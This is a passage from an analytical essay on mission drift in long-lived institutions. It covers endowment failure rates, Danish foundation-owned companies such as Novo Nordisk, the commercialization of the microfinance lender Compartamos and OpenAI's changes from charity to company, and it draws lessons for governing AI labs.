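| A less committed individual's support | 18% | 14 of 22 people over five years |

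The seizure figures are based on the best data, and they are close to the rate at which outside forces closed the Benedictine abbeys, 0.11% a year. However, they count only complete losses, so a fund that lost half its assets twice would be counted as a survivor. Foundations may also be easier targets than ordinary shareholders, because a government can redirect their money without taking anyone's savings.

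Nobody has published a list of the institutions behind the 0.5% figure or a rule for deciding which had kept their values, so it is not a measured rate. Another argument for the same number uses the rate at which countries cease to exist. But a country can last for centuries while its aims change completely, so that rate measures survival at best. The choice between 0.5% and 2% matters a great deal over 30 years.

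The figures for individuals are easy to misread because the 2018 tally counted giving less as drift, even if the person hadn't quit. It didn't count changing causes. The tally covered 16 people who gave about half their income, or made a comparable commitment, and 22 whose commitment was closer to 10%. After five years, 9 of the first group and 8 of the second were still at their old level. *More empirical data on value drift*, a 2020 review of six samples, estimates that only about two of the 16 had given up altogether. In another of its samples, 10 of the 69 people who attended a retreat in 2014 had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had.

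The review's overall guess is that 10% of the most engaged people reduce their involvement in the first five years, 7% of those remaining do so in the next five, and 15% of those still remaining do so over the following twenty. About 71% would then stay involved for 30 years. This assumes that the movement survives, and according to the review, no major scandal had yet tested it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed two years later.

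An institution could drift from its purpose much more slowly than an individual. If each of five trustees has a 10% chance of losing interest in a given year, there is a 41% chance that at least one will, but the other four can replace that person with someone who cares about the purpose. This works only if the trustees lose interest independently. If they all listen to the same staff and friends and read the same newspapers, they may change their minds together and choose successors who agree with them.

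### Why endowments fail together

Trammell gives an example of how shared risks distort the historical record. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that somebody conquers a country and seizes all its endowments. Each endowment then has a 78% chance of lasting its first 50 years but only a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000. Even if the country has a thousand endowments, one conquest ends them all, so a historian looking back after a millennium will almost certainly find that every one failed. The historian might then conclude that endowments are much more fragile than a 0.5% annual risk implies.

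Critics of very long-lived trusts reply that an endowment lost to conquest is still lost, whatever happened to its neighbors. They are right about trusts meant to last a thousand years, but the example is more encouraging for a founder who cares about the next 50. It also shows that even a thousand failures may reveal little, because they could all result from a single event. One event in 1802 and 1803 caused most of the 48 closures of German abbeys by outside forces.

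Because failures cluster, where an endowment is held can matter as much as its rules. A founder facing this risk who keeps everything in one country has a 22% chance of losing it all within 50 years. Splitting the money between two countries with independent risks leaves the expected loss unchanged but reduces the chance of losing everything to about 5%. Two foundations in different countries can still drift from their missions in the same direction if they hire from the same universities and take advice from the same experts.

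### Spending down or lasting for ever

A founder can also limit the danger by requiring a spend-down, which means giving everything away by a set date. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, opposed permanent endowments and told his trustees to spend all his fund's money within 25 years of his death. They finished in 1948, 16 years after his death. The industrialist John M. Olin had watched Henry Ford II leave the Ford Foundation and wanted his own foundation to close while people who knew his views still ran it. It closed in 2005, 23 years after he died.

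Even a small annual risk of mission drift adds up over time. Suppose a fund has a 2% chance of losing its mission each year and spends the same amount annually. About 83% of its spending can be expected to serve the mission if it closes after 20 years, compared with about 64% if it closes after 50.

The main argument for waiting is that investments grow. Global shares have returned about 5% a year after inflation over the long run, so $1 million becomes $4.3 million in 30 years. On average, $3.7 million of that would reach the mission if the annual drift rate were 0.5%, and $2.4 million if it were 2%. At about 4.8%, drift cancels the returns and waiting has no financial advantage. Trammell concludes that donors who care about the future as much as the present should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. But in this model a single fund either keeps its mission or loses it entirely,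 so the risk should worry a founder with only one fund more than a movement with fifty.

The calculation also treats a dollar of good work as equally valuable whenever it happens. Galle (2016), in *Pay It Forward?*, argues that waiting gives up the chance to learn from early successes and failures, and moves money from a time when it is scarce to one when foundations will be richer. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people now and letting them invest it in an index fund. If they can earn the same 7% as a foundation, it is hard to see what they gain from the foundation holding the money for a century. The objection is weaker for AI research, because a donor can't give money to a field that doesn't yet exist.

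There are stronger arguments for permanent foundations than investment returns. A lasting foundation can build expertise, support work that takes longer than one generation, and keep money ready for a crisis. A founder who sets a closing date may choose the wrong one. If a fund spends its last dollar in 2045 and the worst danger comes in 2050, it will have nothing left when money is most needed, even though it kept to its purpose. Galle accepts the arguments about expertise and crises but points out that neither justifies a permanent cap on spending. A foundation saving for emergencies must be free to spend heavily when one comes.

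American law tends to favor permanent charitable funds. According to Galle, about fifteen states presume that managers act imprudently if they spend more than 7% of a charity's assets in a year, and nearly all presume that a donor who restricts a gift also wants it to last forever. A founder who wants the fund to close by a certain date, or wants trustees to be able to spend all of it in an emergency, therefore has to put that in writing.

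Founders can also choose an option between a fixed closing date and perpetuity. Galle favors payout requirements high enough that a foundation must attract new donors to survive. A founder could write a similar rule into the charter, such as one that closes the fund after 20 years unless outsiders contribute a set amount of new money. The trustees would then have to persuade outsiders that the work was still worth doing. But those donors might have their own aims, so the fund would again face the pressure from funders that its endowment had removed.

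## Danish companies owned by foundations

Danish founders have often put their companies under an industrial foundation, a self-governing non-profit foundation that owns or controls a business. The foundation can keep control with a minority of the shares. The Ford Foundation, by contrast, held shares in the Ford Motor Company that carried no votes, so it could spend the dividends but couldn't direct the business. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015) puts the number of economically significant industrial foundations in Denmark at about 400. The brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk all have such owners. The model matters for AI because it puts a working company under a foundation with a written purpose, and the OpenAI Foundation controls its company in a related way.

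### How the structure works

A company comes under foundation ownership when its owner, who often has no heir able or willing to take over, irrevocably gives its shares to a foundation. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, point out that the heirs of a family company can sell it, whereas a foundation has no owners who could profit from a sale or demand dividends.

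A foundation's charter fixes its purpose. The Novo Nordisk Foundation took its present form in a 1989 merger. Its *Articles of Association* list its first object as providing a stable basis for the business and research of Novo Nordisk and a sister company, Novonesis. Support for medical research and for other scientific, humanitarian and social causes comes after that.

The foundation holds its shares in Novo Nordisk through a wholly owned company, Novo Holdings. Investors trade Novo Nordisk's B shares in Copenhagen and New York, while Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which carry ten times as many votes each. The last row of the table is based on the holdings on 8 November 2024, listed on Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* page.

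| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Holdings, A shares | 24.07% | 76.02% |
| Novo Holdings, B shares | 3.98% | 1.26% |
| Everyone else, B shares | 71.95% | 22.72% |

This leaves a lot of room to raise money by issuing B shares. At ten votes to one, the A shares carry at least half the votes as long as they make up at least one-eleventh of the capital, or about 9%. Novo Nordisk could issue enough new B shares to expand its capital to about 2.6 times its present size before the A shares fell to that level.

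The foundation's board decides how to cast the votes. The board has ten members, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Statutory report on foundation governance* for 2025. Employees elect three of them to four-year terms. The other seven serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, for which the charter requires a two-thirds majority. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises the foundation, but no public authority or outside donor can appoint board members.

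When Novo Nordisk pays a dividend, 28% of it goes to Novo Holdings. The foundation's charter requires it to set aside enough to take part in future share issues and so keep control. It can spend the rest on grants.

The charter forbids the foundation to sell Novo Holdings and requires it to block any sale of the A shares. Changing the foundation's purpose or dissolving it requires a unanimous board vote. This protection is strong on paper, but a board-elected member who vetoes a change will need the votes of frustrated colleagues to be re-elected within a year. The employees' representatives may be more likely to hold out, because the rest of the board can't vote them out.

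The foundation may give up control as part of a merger or a share issue if the board thinks this is necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. The public authority and two-thirds of the board must agree.

### What the Danish data show

Thomsen and colleagues tested whether foundation-owned companies behave differently from others. They started from the official register of industrial foundations and excluded those for which business was secondary to charitable or government-linked work, along with financial firms and very small firms. This left 394 companies, which they compared with about 50,000 other Danish companies a year from 2003 to 2012. Because the foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, the researchers separately compared the foundation-owned companies with larger firms and with family firms, defined as those in which a family held at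 least 5%.

The gaps in the table are adjusted for size, profitability, industry and year. The last three rows apply to companies that had not made a loss the year before.

| Foundation-owned companies compared with | All other firms | Larger firms | Family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake (standard deviation) | 3.5 points lower | 2.7 points lower | 2.6 points lower |
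| Odds of closing or being absorbed in a given year | 36% lower | 58% lower | 29% lower, not statistically significant |
| Managers leaving per company per year | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer, weak evidence |
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |

More equity means less debt, so a company can survive a worse year before its creditors take over. The higher equity of foundation-owned companies is the most consistent result in the study and probably part of why they last.

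After a loss-making year, however, managers left foundation-owned companies about as often as they left other firms, and more often than they left family firms. This exception to the result on managers matters more for AI labs than the average does. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that families find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives. Foundations evidently don't have this difficulty, and they seem to respond to poor financial results much as other owners would.

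There is little evidence that these companies invest more for the long term. They averaged 0.48 on an index that combines nine accounting measures and runs from 0 to 1, while other firms averaged 0.46. On the investment part of the index, they scored no higher than family firms and lower than other large firms.

Among companies that reached the age of 30, the share gone by 60 was 30% for foundation-owned companies and 80% for the others. Those shares correspond to annual risks of about 1.2% and 5.2%. The paper also reports that 1.5% of foundation-owned companies and 2.8% of others closed or merged into another firm. It describes these as totals for the whole period, but they are more likely to be annual rates, because the underlying variable counts closures year by year. At those rates, 64% of foundation-owned companies and 43% of others would last 30 years. Even the lowest of these annual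 rates, 1.2%, is several times the abbeys' closure rate of 0.18%.

The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the published paper and a draft by the same four researchers differ by a factor of two. The published paper reports that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive past age 40, while the draft, *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018), reports 60%. Both report 10% for other companies, so they agree that foundation-owned companies are more likely to last that long.

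### Did the foundations cause the stability?

Founders usually set up a foundation late, perhaps 30 years after starting the company. Suppose 100 founders all plan to do this, but 60 of their companies fail first. The 40 survivors are recorded as foundation-owned and the 60 failures as ordinary companies. Foundation-owned companies then look much more likely to survive, even though the 60 failed before any foundation was set up. Starting the comparison at age 30 removes some of this bias but not all of it, because some founders or their children wait longer.

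Founders may also be more likely to give a company to a foundation if it is healthy, since a founder whose business is failing is more likely to sell it or close it. Thomsen and colleagues consider this selection very likely and say that their method can't separate it from the effect of foundation ownership.

As a partial check in their draft, Børsting and colleagues paired foundation-owned companies with similar companies under other ownership. In the paired sample, three of their four measures of stable ownership no longer showed a statistically significant difference, but the gap in debt remained, at 46% of assets against 61%. The researchers distrusted the pairing because Denmark has few comparable companies in the same industry. They argued that foundation ownership mainly causes the stability, because foundations rarely buy or sell companies and founders often choose the structure for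 tax reasons. That is a fair argument against the idea that foundations choose companies that are already sound, but founders of sound companies may still be the ones who create foundations.

The original paper did not mention that industrial foundations helped pay for the research. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) lists nine of them as funders alongside Copenhagen Business School, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Carlsberg Foundation. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom, and their data came from mandatory company filings, so there is no particular reason to doubt the figures. The funding is a better reason to examine which questions the researchers chose to study. Industrial foundations exist to provide stable ownership and long survival, and the original paper ends with a call for policymakers to reconsider legal barriers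 to such foundations.

There is fairly strong evidence that foundations keep hold of their companies and finance them cautiously, and weaker evidence that foundation ownership makes companies survive longer. Nobody measured whether the companies' conduct serves a purpose other than business.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces the company's board

Novo Nordisk launched the weight-loss drug Wegovy in 2021 and for a time was Europe's most valuable company. Its American rival Eli Lilly then overtook it. By October 2025 Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value in a year, and the company had replaced its chief executive and planned to cut 11% of its workforce.

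Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that its board and the foundation disagreed about further changes. The directors had proposed adding a few people with new skills to the board while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a more extensive overhaul. Seven of the eight directors elected by shareholders, including the chair, Helge Lund, would not stand again. Lund said one reason for calling an early election was that the foundation held a majority of the votes.

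On 14 November, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as Novo Nordisk's new chair. Sørensen was the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016 and already chaired the foundation, a post he kept. The result was certain because the foundation could outvote all the other shareholders combined. Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025) reported that the fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason. The California teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes.

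Sørensen argued that the old board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market and had let the company overexpand. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) quotes him calling this "a huge failure". On this view, the structure worked as its designers intended, because a committed owner saw trouble and replaced the directors within weeks, when scattered shareholders might have needed a long campaign. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) also presented the arrangement as temporary. Sørensen was to serve for two or three years, support the new management and find a successor.

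Other investors saw a concentration of power. In *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair*, Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) described Sørensen's dual role as chair of the foundation and the company as unprecedented in the company's history and a test of foundation ownership. Normally the foundation's board can judge the company's directors from a distance, but if the turnaround fails, Sørensen will be leading the board that has to decide whether he should go. He also chairs the company committee that oversees nominations to its board. By March 2026, five of the eight shareholder-elected directors again counted as independent under the Danish code. This partly answers the complaint, but the foundation has the votes to elect or remove all five.

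Both sides have a point. Each can cite the charter's goal of a "stable basis" for the business, one to defend continuity and the other to defend a purge. The change is hard to call mission drift, because the foundation's first purpose is commercial and it acted for commercial reasons.

The episode shows that this safeguard can work. The foundation used its power over the board and its decision stood, whereas the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023 was reversed. But apart from the difference in legal form, the Novo Nordisk Foundation had the new chief executive's support and was pressing for faster growth. A safety foundation would need its power most when managers and investors wanted to release a product and it did not. The events of 2025 are not evidence that a foundation would prevail in that situation, and they show that a foundation can be more impatient for commercial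 success than the independent directors it removes.

### If the purpose were to limit the product

The foundation that owns Novo Nordisk has to favor the company's business interests. If other shareholders proposed changing the company's objects to exclude a risky class of drugs, the foundation's charter would require it to vote against the change unless two-thirds of its own board and the Danish authorities had approved it. Børsting and colleagues examined 119 foundation charters and found a duty to act in the company's best interest in 68% of them. They did not count how many charters require a company to give up profit for safety, but probably few do.

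A safety foundation would have to reverse this default by requiring its board to oppose any proposal to loosen the limits. It would also need a different exit clause. Novo Nordisk's owner is allowed to give up control to keep the business competitive, and an AI lab in a close race could give the same reason at almost any time.

A controlling owner with many votes and little capital loses less money when the company holds back. If a lab with Novo Nordisk's share structure postponed a model and lost $2 billion in profit that it would have paid out in full, its foundation would give up $560 million. The other shareholders, who have less than a quarter of the votes, would give up $1.44 billion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors without owning any equity, would lose no money from such a delay.

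But $560 million is still a lot of grant money to lose, especially for a foundation that depends on one company. Its staff could argue in good faith that releasing the model would pay for more safety research. A founder could weaken this argument by giving the foundation a separate endowment, large enough to fund its work for years without dividends from the lab.

People who buy Novo Nordisk's B shares know that its controlling owner, like them, wants the company to sell more medicine. Investors would pay less for shares in a lab whose owner might halt its best product, or would not buy them at all. Thomsen and colleagues write that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their own expansion, and according to Copenhagen Business School, foundation-owned companies grow more slowly than others. A frontier lab relies heavily on outside investors, so losing them would hurt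 it sooner than it would hurt a brewery. American founders face another obstacle, because US law heavily fines foundations that have a controlling interest of 20% or more in a business.

Long survival would also be a poor measure of a safety lab's success. A drug maker that closes has failed its foundation, but a safety lab that closes because it can't make its models safe may have kept its mission. The lab's charter should therefore allow closure and state where the assets go. The foundation that owns Novo Nordisk already has the second of these rules, since anything left after its dissolution must serve the same purposes.

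Finally, a safety foundation would need board members who can judge for themselves whether a model is too dangerous, and a right to see test results before the lab's managers have decided what to do about them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation already reserves at least two board seats for people with medical or scientific backgrounds. The public supervisor's job would also become harder, because an official can easily check whether a foundation has sold its A shares, but not whether its board was right to release a model. A founder could make this easier to check by writing a specific test into the charter and requiring the foundation to block any model that fails it. The test would soon go out of date, as the terms of the waqf deeds did, so the charter would also have to name someone with no stake in the lab's profits who could replace the test.

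## Microfinance: lenders to the poor that became commercial banks

Microfinance is a closer parallel to an AI lab that began as a charity than the Danish foundations are, because the companies those foundations own were businesses from the start. Microfinance lenders make small loans, often of a few hundred dollars, to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many started as non-profits that depended on donations and later became companies so that they could raise more capital. Critics feared that they would then neglect the poor, and researchers have studied mission drift in the industry ever since.

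### How Compartamos became a bank

Compartamos began in 1990 as a Mexican non-profit that lent to poor women, mostly in the countryside. By 2000 it had about 60,000 borrowers and wanted more money than donors were likely to give. It set up a for-profit finance company with other investors to take over the lending. The company received a full banking license in 2006, and on 20 April 2007 its owners sold about 30% of the shares to the public for roughly $450 million.

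The Consultative Group to Assist the Poor (CGAP), which development agencies set up to promote financial services for poor people, analyzed the sale two months later in *CGAP Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering* (2007). CGAP was partly judging its own work, because it had given the non-profit $2 million in 1996.

The original owners had paid about $6 million for their shares. The sale valued the bank at more than $1.5 billion, which gave them a return of about 100% a year for eight years. They sold only existing shares, so the bank received none of the proceeds.

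| Owner | Stake before the sale | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Compartamos, the original non-profit | 39.2% | More than $100 million |
| ACCION, an American non-profit that supports microfinance | 18.1% | About $135 million |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank | 10.6% | About $40 million |
| Directors, managers and other private Mexican investors | 32.2% | More than $150 million |

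The original non-profit planned to spend its share on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. CGAP concluded that aid money had not improperly enriched anyone, because donations had bought shares only for non-profits and private investors had paid for their own. CGAP was more worried about where the profits came from.

### What the borrowers paid for

In 2005, Compartamos earned 86% a year in interest on its loans, and sales tax pushed the cost to borrowers above 100%. The median microfinance lender worldwide earned 31%. Small loans explain much of the difference, since a loan officer may spend as long on a loan of $100 as on one of $1,000. In 2008, the Star Tribune put the bank's operating cost at about $152 a year per client, or 34% of the average loan of $450. That excludes the cost of the bank's own borrowing and its losses on bad debts.

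Profit explains much of the rest. The company's return on equity, its yearly profit as a share of the owners' capital, was above 50%, while 15% was normal for Mexican banks. CGAP calculated that the company could have earned a 15% return by charging 68% interest instead of 86%. The difference is about $80 a year on the average 2006 loan of $440.

The high rates dated from 1995, when Mexican inflation soared and the non-profit raised its charges to keep up. After inflation fell, the managers left the rates high and used the profits to reach new borrowers. CGAP thought this was defensible as long as Compartamos was a non-profit, because all the profit went to serving poor Mexicans. From 2000, the same policy also enriched private shareholders, who owned about a third of the company. The change is easy to miss because the bank treated its clients much as before. Its interest rate fell over those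 years, so an outsider who watched only the rate would have seen an improvement.

### Yunus and the bank's defenders

The bank's best-known critic was Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006 for lending to the poor. Grameen charged 20% interest. NextBillion's *Online Extra* (2007), an excerpt from a BusinessWeek article, quotes Yunus as saying that microcredit was meant to fight the moneylender, "not to become the money lender". Lewis (2008) also argued that the bank Yunus criticized had achieved its commercial success at the expense of its social mission.

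Compartamos's two chief executives, Carlos Danel and Carlos Labarthe, replied that profit let them reach far more people than charity could. In *A Letter to Our Peers*, they wrote that their mission was still to create opportunities for people who had been excluded from them. According to the World Bank's *Muhammad Yunus challenges Compartamos bank*, 88% of clients came back for another loan. The number of borrowers grew by 24% a year from 1996 to 2000 and by 46% a year from 2000 to 2006. At the earlier rate, Compartamos would have had about 230,000 borrowers at the end of 2006 instead of 616,000.

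Yunus's comparison with Grameen is unfair on costs. Staff are much more expensive in Mexico than in Bangladesh, and an interest rate of 20% wouldn't have covered even Compartamos's running costs, which were 36% of its loans. But the defenders' figures don't show that growth required such high profits. CGAP pointed out that Compartamos had borrowed only $1.35 for each dollar of equity, and that investors with social aims were competing to fund lenders of its quality. Selling them new shares would have paid for growth but diluted the existing owners' stakes. Compartamos preferred ordinary commercial investors, partly to convince Mexican banks that microfinance was a real business. Ashta and Hudon, in *To whom should we be fair?*, also think the company could have met its objectives without the ethical compromises.

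Compartamos's decision to become a company was probably a legitimate revision. CGAP says that everyone involved, including the donors, had expected early on that this would be necessary to reach very large numbers of people. The pricing after 2000 is harder to defend, because the founders' reasons justified high interest rates only as far as growth depended on them. This is an outside judgment, since CGAP had no access to the company's internal decisions.

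### Why the non-profit owners did not step in

Before the sale, three institutions committed to development held two-thirds of the shares, so they could have insisted on lower interest rates. CGAP found their failure to do so more troubling than almost anything else in the company's history, but offered no explanation.

One possible explanation is that the owners had good uses for the money. If the original non-profit had given up profit to help borrowers, it would have had less for nutrition programs. The managers also had large personal stakes, and no shareholder was specifically responsible for representing borrowers.

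CGAP argued that the conflict between clients and investors began in 2000, when private investors came in, and that the 2007 sale only made it visible. But the sale also made the conflict harder to reverse. It left the three institutions with slightly less than half the shares, and the new investors had paid 27 times the company's 2006 earnings. At that level of profit, their shares would have earned less than 4% a year, so the new investors had little reason to accept lower interest rates on the company's loans.

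The bank's parent company, now called Gentera, is much larger than it was. El Economista's *Gentera reportó utilidades por 2,342 millones de pesos en el tercer trimestre* (2026) reported a record 6.87 million clients in Mexico and Peru and profits of 7.2 billion pesos in nine months. Its chief executive still describes its purpose as serving more clients and widening access to finance. Gentera (2026) reported a return on equity of 26.5% for the first quarter, about half the level before the share sale. Competition may have lowered the return, as CGAP had hoped, but the group now includes other businesses, so the comparison is rough.

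### Did the whole industry drift?

Compartamos was an extreme case. *Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) studied 379 lenders in 74 countries, using rating agencies' data from 1998 to 2008. Its main sign of drift was a rise in the average loan size, on the assumption that poorer people borrow less.

The study found no general drift. The average loan was slightly smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although income per person in developing countries almost doubled over the study period. Older lenders didn't make larger loans than younger ones. The lenders did more group and rural lending over time, which also suggests that they were still reaching the poor. However, they gave less priority to women.

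Within the sample, lenders with higher profits or higher costs per client tended to make larger loans. A simplified version of the paper's model shows why:

average loan = (profit per client + cost per client) ÷ interest margin

Suppose a lender charges borrowers 30 percentage points more than it pays for funds, each client costs $60 a year to serve, and the owners want $15 of profit per client. The average loan must then be $250. If the owners demand $30, the average loan must rise to $300, unless the lender can cut its cost per client to $45. Costs mattered more than profits in the data. When the cost per client rose by one standard deviation, the average loan rose by about 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for profit. Mersland and Strøm therefore advise lenders to worry less about commercialization and more about efficiency.

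The formula also shows a weakness in their measure. A lender whose owners want a profit of $30 per client can keep the average loan at $250 and raise its margin from 30 to 36 percentage points. The extra profit then comes from its existing borrowers, which the average loan size doesn't show. The main complaint about Compartamos was that it increased its profit this way.

Average loan size can also rise when a lender has not moved toward richer clients. The average Compartamos loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, and CGAP attributed much of the rise to a decision to offer larger first loans, which almost all clients chose at once. Borrowers may also take larger loans because their businesses have grown, as the lender hoped. CGAP would have been more concerned if the bank had moved its branches to richer neighborhoods. Researchers use loan size mainly because nearly every lender reports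 it, and Armendáriz and Szafarz accept it as a measure of poverty only "for the sake of argument".

Another study of the same period, *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), did find signs of drift. It examined 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries and found that, among those commercializing rapidly, average loans grew as they took on wealthier clients. Both this result and the finding of no drift could be right, because a minority of fast-changing lenders can drift while the industry average stays flat. Mersland and Strøm also followed each lender for only four to six years, and all the lenders had agreed to be rated, usually to attract outside funding. In their paper, they call for separate research on non-profits that became companies, the group most relevant to AI labs.

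### Who pays, who benefits and who controls the board

Scholars call organizations that combine a charity with a business "hybrids". *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) divides them into two types. An integrated hybrid pursues its social and financial goals through a single activity, while a differentiated hybrid has a separate activity for each (Wolf and Mair, 2019, *Governance in integrated hybrid organizations*). A microfinance lender is integrated, because the loan that earns the interest is also meant to help the borrower. A museum that pays for free school visits with profits from its restaurant is differentiated, so its managers could cancel the visits without losing restaurant customers.

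An integrated hybrid, whose customers are the people it aims to help, has some protection against mission drift because customers who get a bad deal can leave. But Compartamos's borrowers had few other lenders to choose from. CGAP described the lender's position in the 1990s as close to a monopoly, and its main rival in 2006 charged almost as much.

An AI lab is only partly integrated. Its customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data, so the lab can earn money from that kind of safety. But most of the people it hopes to protect from a catastrophe will never buy anything from it, and some aren't born yet. Suppose a round of testing costs $50 million and prevents an expected $1 billion of harm, of which the lab's customers would suffer 1%. The testing is worth only $10 million to them, so they wouldn't pay for it even if they understood the risk perfectly.

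Competition also works differently in AI. In Mexico, competition among lenders should eventually make loans cheaper for the poor, and CGAP was counting on this. AI customers may likewise get better and cheaper products when more labs compete, but the labs may spend less time on testing, which leaves everyone else worse off. A lab therefore can't rely on the market to correct its drift from its mission, even in the long run.

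Ebrahim and colleagues identify two difficulties in governing a hybrid organization. Its board is accountable for both social and financial results, and it answers to several groups with different interests. Profit is easy to measure and investors can usually vote, so both difficulties tend to push the board toward financial goals. Researchers can at least ask microfinance clients whether they are better off, but an AI lab's effect on the risk of disaster is much harder to check.

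*Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* (Cornforth, 2014) describes two broad responses. An organization can put its commercial and social work in separate units, or combine them and select and train staff to care about both. At an AI lab, a safety team with its own budget and management is harder for the sales department to pressure, but it may have little influence over what the lab releases. Safety researchers who work inside the product teams have more influence but face the same deadlines as everyone else.

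The Compartamos case suggests that having well-meaning owners in the majority is not enough to protect a mission unless somebody has a specific duty to the people the organization is supposed to serve. Outsiders judging OpenAI's conversion or Anthropic's public listing can also ask whether a share sale funds the company's work or pays existing shareholders.

Donors have the most influence before private investors arrive. CGAP attached no conditions about future interest rates or profits to its 1996 grant. It later admitted that it had hardly considered that profits could be so high, and had trusted the leaders' motives or future competition to keep profits reasonable. It still thought such a condition would probably have been inappropriate or impractical. A looser one might have worked, such as a charter rule requiring the new company to put any return on equity above 25% toward lower interest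 rates. Returns averaged more than 53% a year after 2000, so the rule would have taken effect long before the shares went on sale.

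## OpenAI: from research charity to company

OpenAI began as a charity in December 2015 and has changed its structure twice. In 2019 it set up a company whose investors could earn limited profits, and in October 2025 it removed the limits. Between those two changes, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. Throughout, someone had the legal authority to protect the mission, but some of those who held it were much better able to use it than others.

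### The charity, 2015 to 2018

Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. As a charity, it could not pay profits to owners. OpenAI wrote in its application for tax exemption that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities, according to The Himalayan Times. That statement described the founders' intentions but did not bind their successors.

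The directors could enforce the charity's purpose. So could the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its offices. But a purpose of benefiting humanity excludes very little, as does the Ford Foundation's charter. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, was more specific. In it, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. AGI meant AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival qualified, and no outsider could enforce the promise.

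The charity's main weakness was a lack of money. Its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but its income from 2016 to 2019 was only about $129 million, according to the tax data in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. In 2018 it spent $51.5 million, slightly more than it took in. Musk, a major donor, left the board that February.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power and attract staff. The charity kept control through a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, which is listed in OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022). OpenAI also capped investors' returns, with anything above the caps going to the charity. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times what they put in. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors'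 interests conflicted with the mission.

This change was probably a legitimate revision, like Compartamos's decision to become a company. The founders wanted a leading research lab and had learned that donations would not pay for one. The caps also preserved part of their original restraint. But nobody outside the organization had to approve the change, and the same board could later agree to loosen the caps.

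The charity soon became very small. Fortune (2026) reports that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. It had 113 employees in 2018, 11 in 2020 and one in 2024. The people who did the work now had a financial interest in the company's growth. OpenAI disclosed in its tax return for 2022 that nine of the directors, officers and highly paid staff listed on its 2019 return had received "profits interests", which entitle the holder to a share of future profits.

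### The board dismisses Sam Altman

By 2023, the main safeguard was a board that could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. It had nine voting members at the end of 2022, but three left during 2023 and the board did not replace them. On 17 November 2023, four of the remaining six removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell some of their stakes in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The charity's tax return for that year lists three voting directors and two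 employees.

The directors acted within their powers when they dismissed Altman, and no investor outvoted them. But the dismissal was useful only if the company survived it. The charity had $23 million in assets, far too little to rebuild the lab if the staff left. The board had also given employees little reason to support it. It named an interim chief executive, replaced her two days later, and never explained in detail what Altman had done.

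It is less clear that the directors were defending the mission. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The review also found that they had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that the board could not use its main power, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI had already drifted from its mission.

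### The mission statement in the tax filings

American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax return. Willison collected OpenAI's versions from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026). The table uses OpenAI's own returns (*Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*) for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, copies of the text from Siviq for 2018 and Intellispect for 2021, and Willison for the other years.

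| Tax year | Main aim | Wording about safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, and share plans openly | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without the sentence about openness | The same | Included |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | The same | Included |
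| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same as in 2021 | Included |
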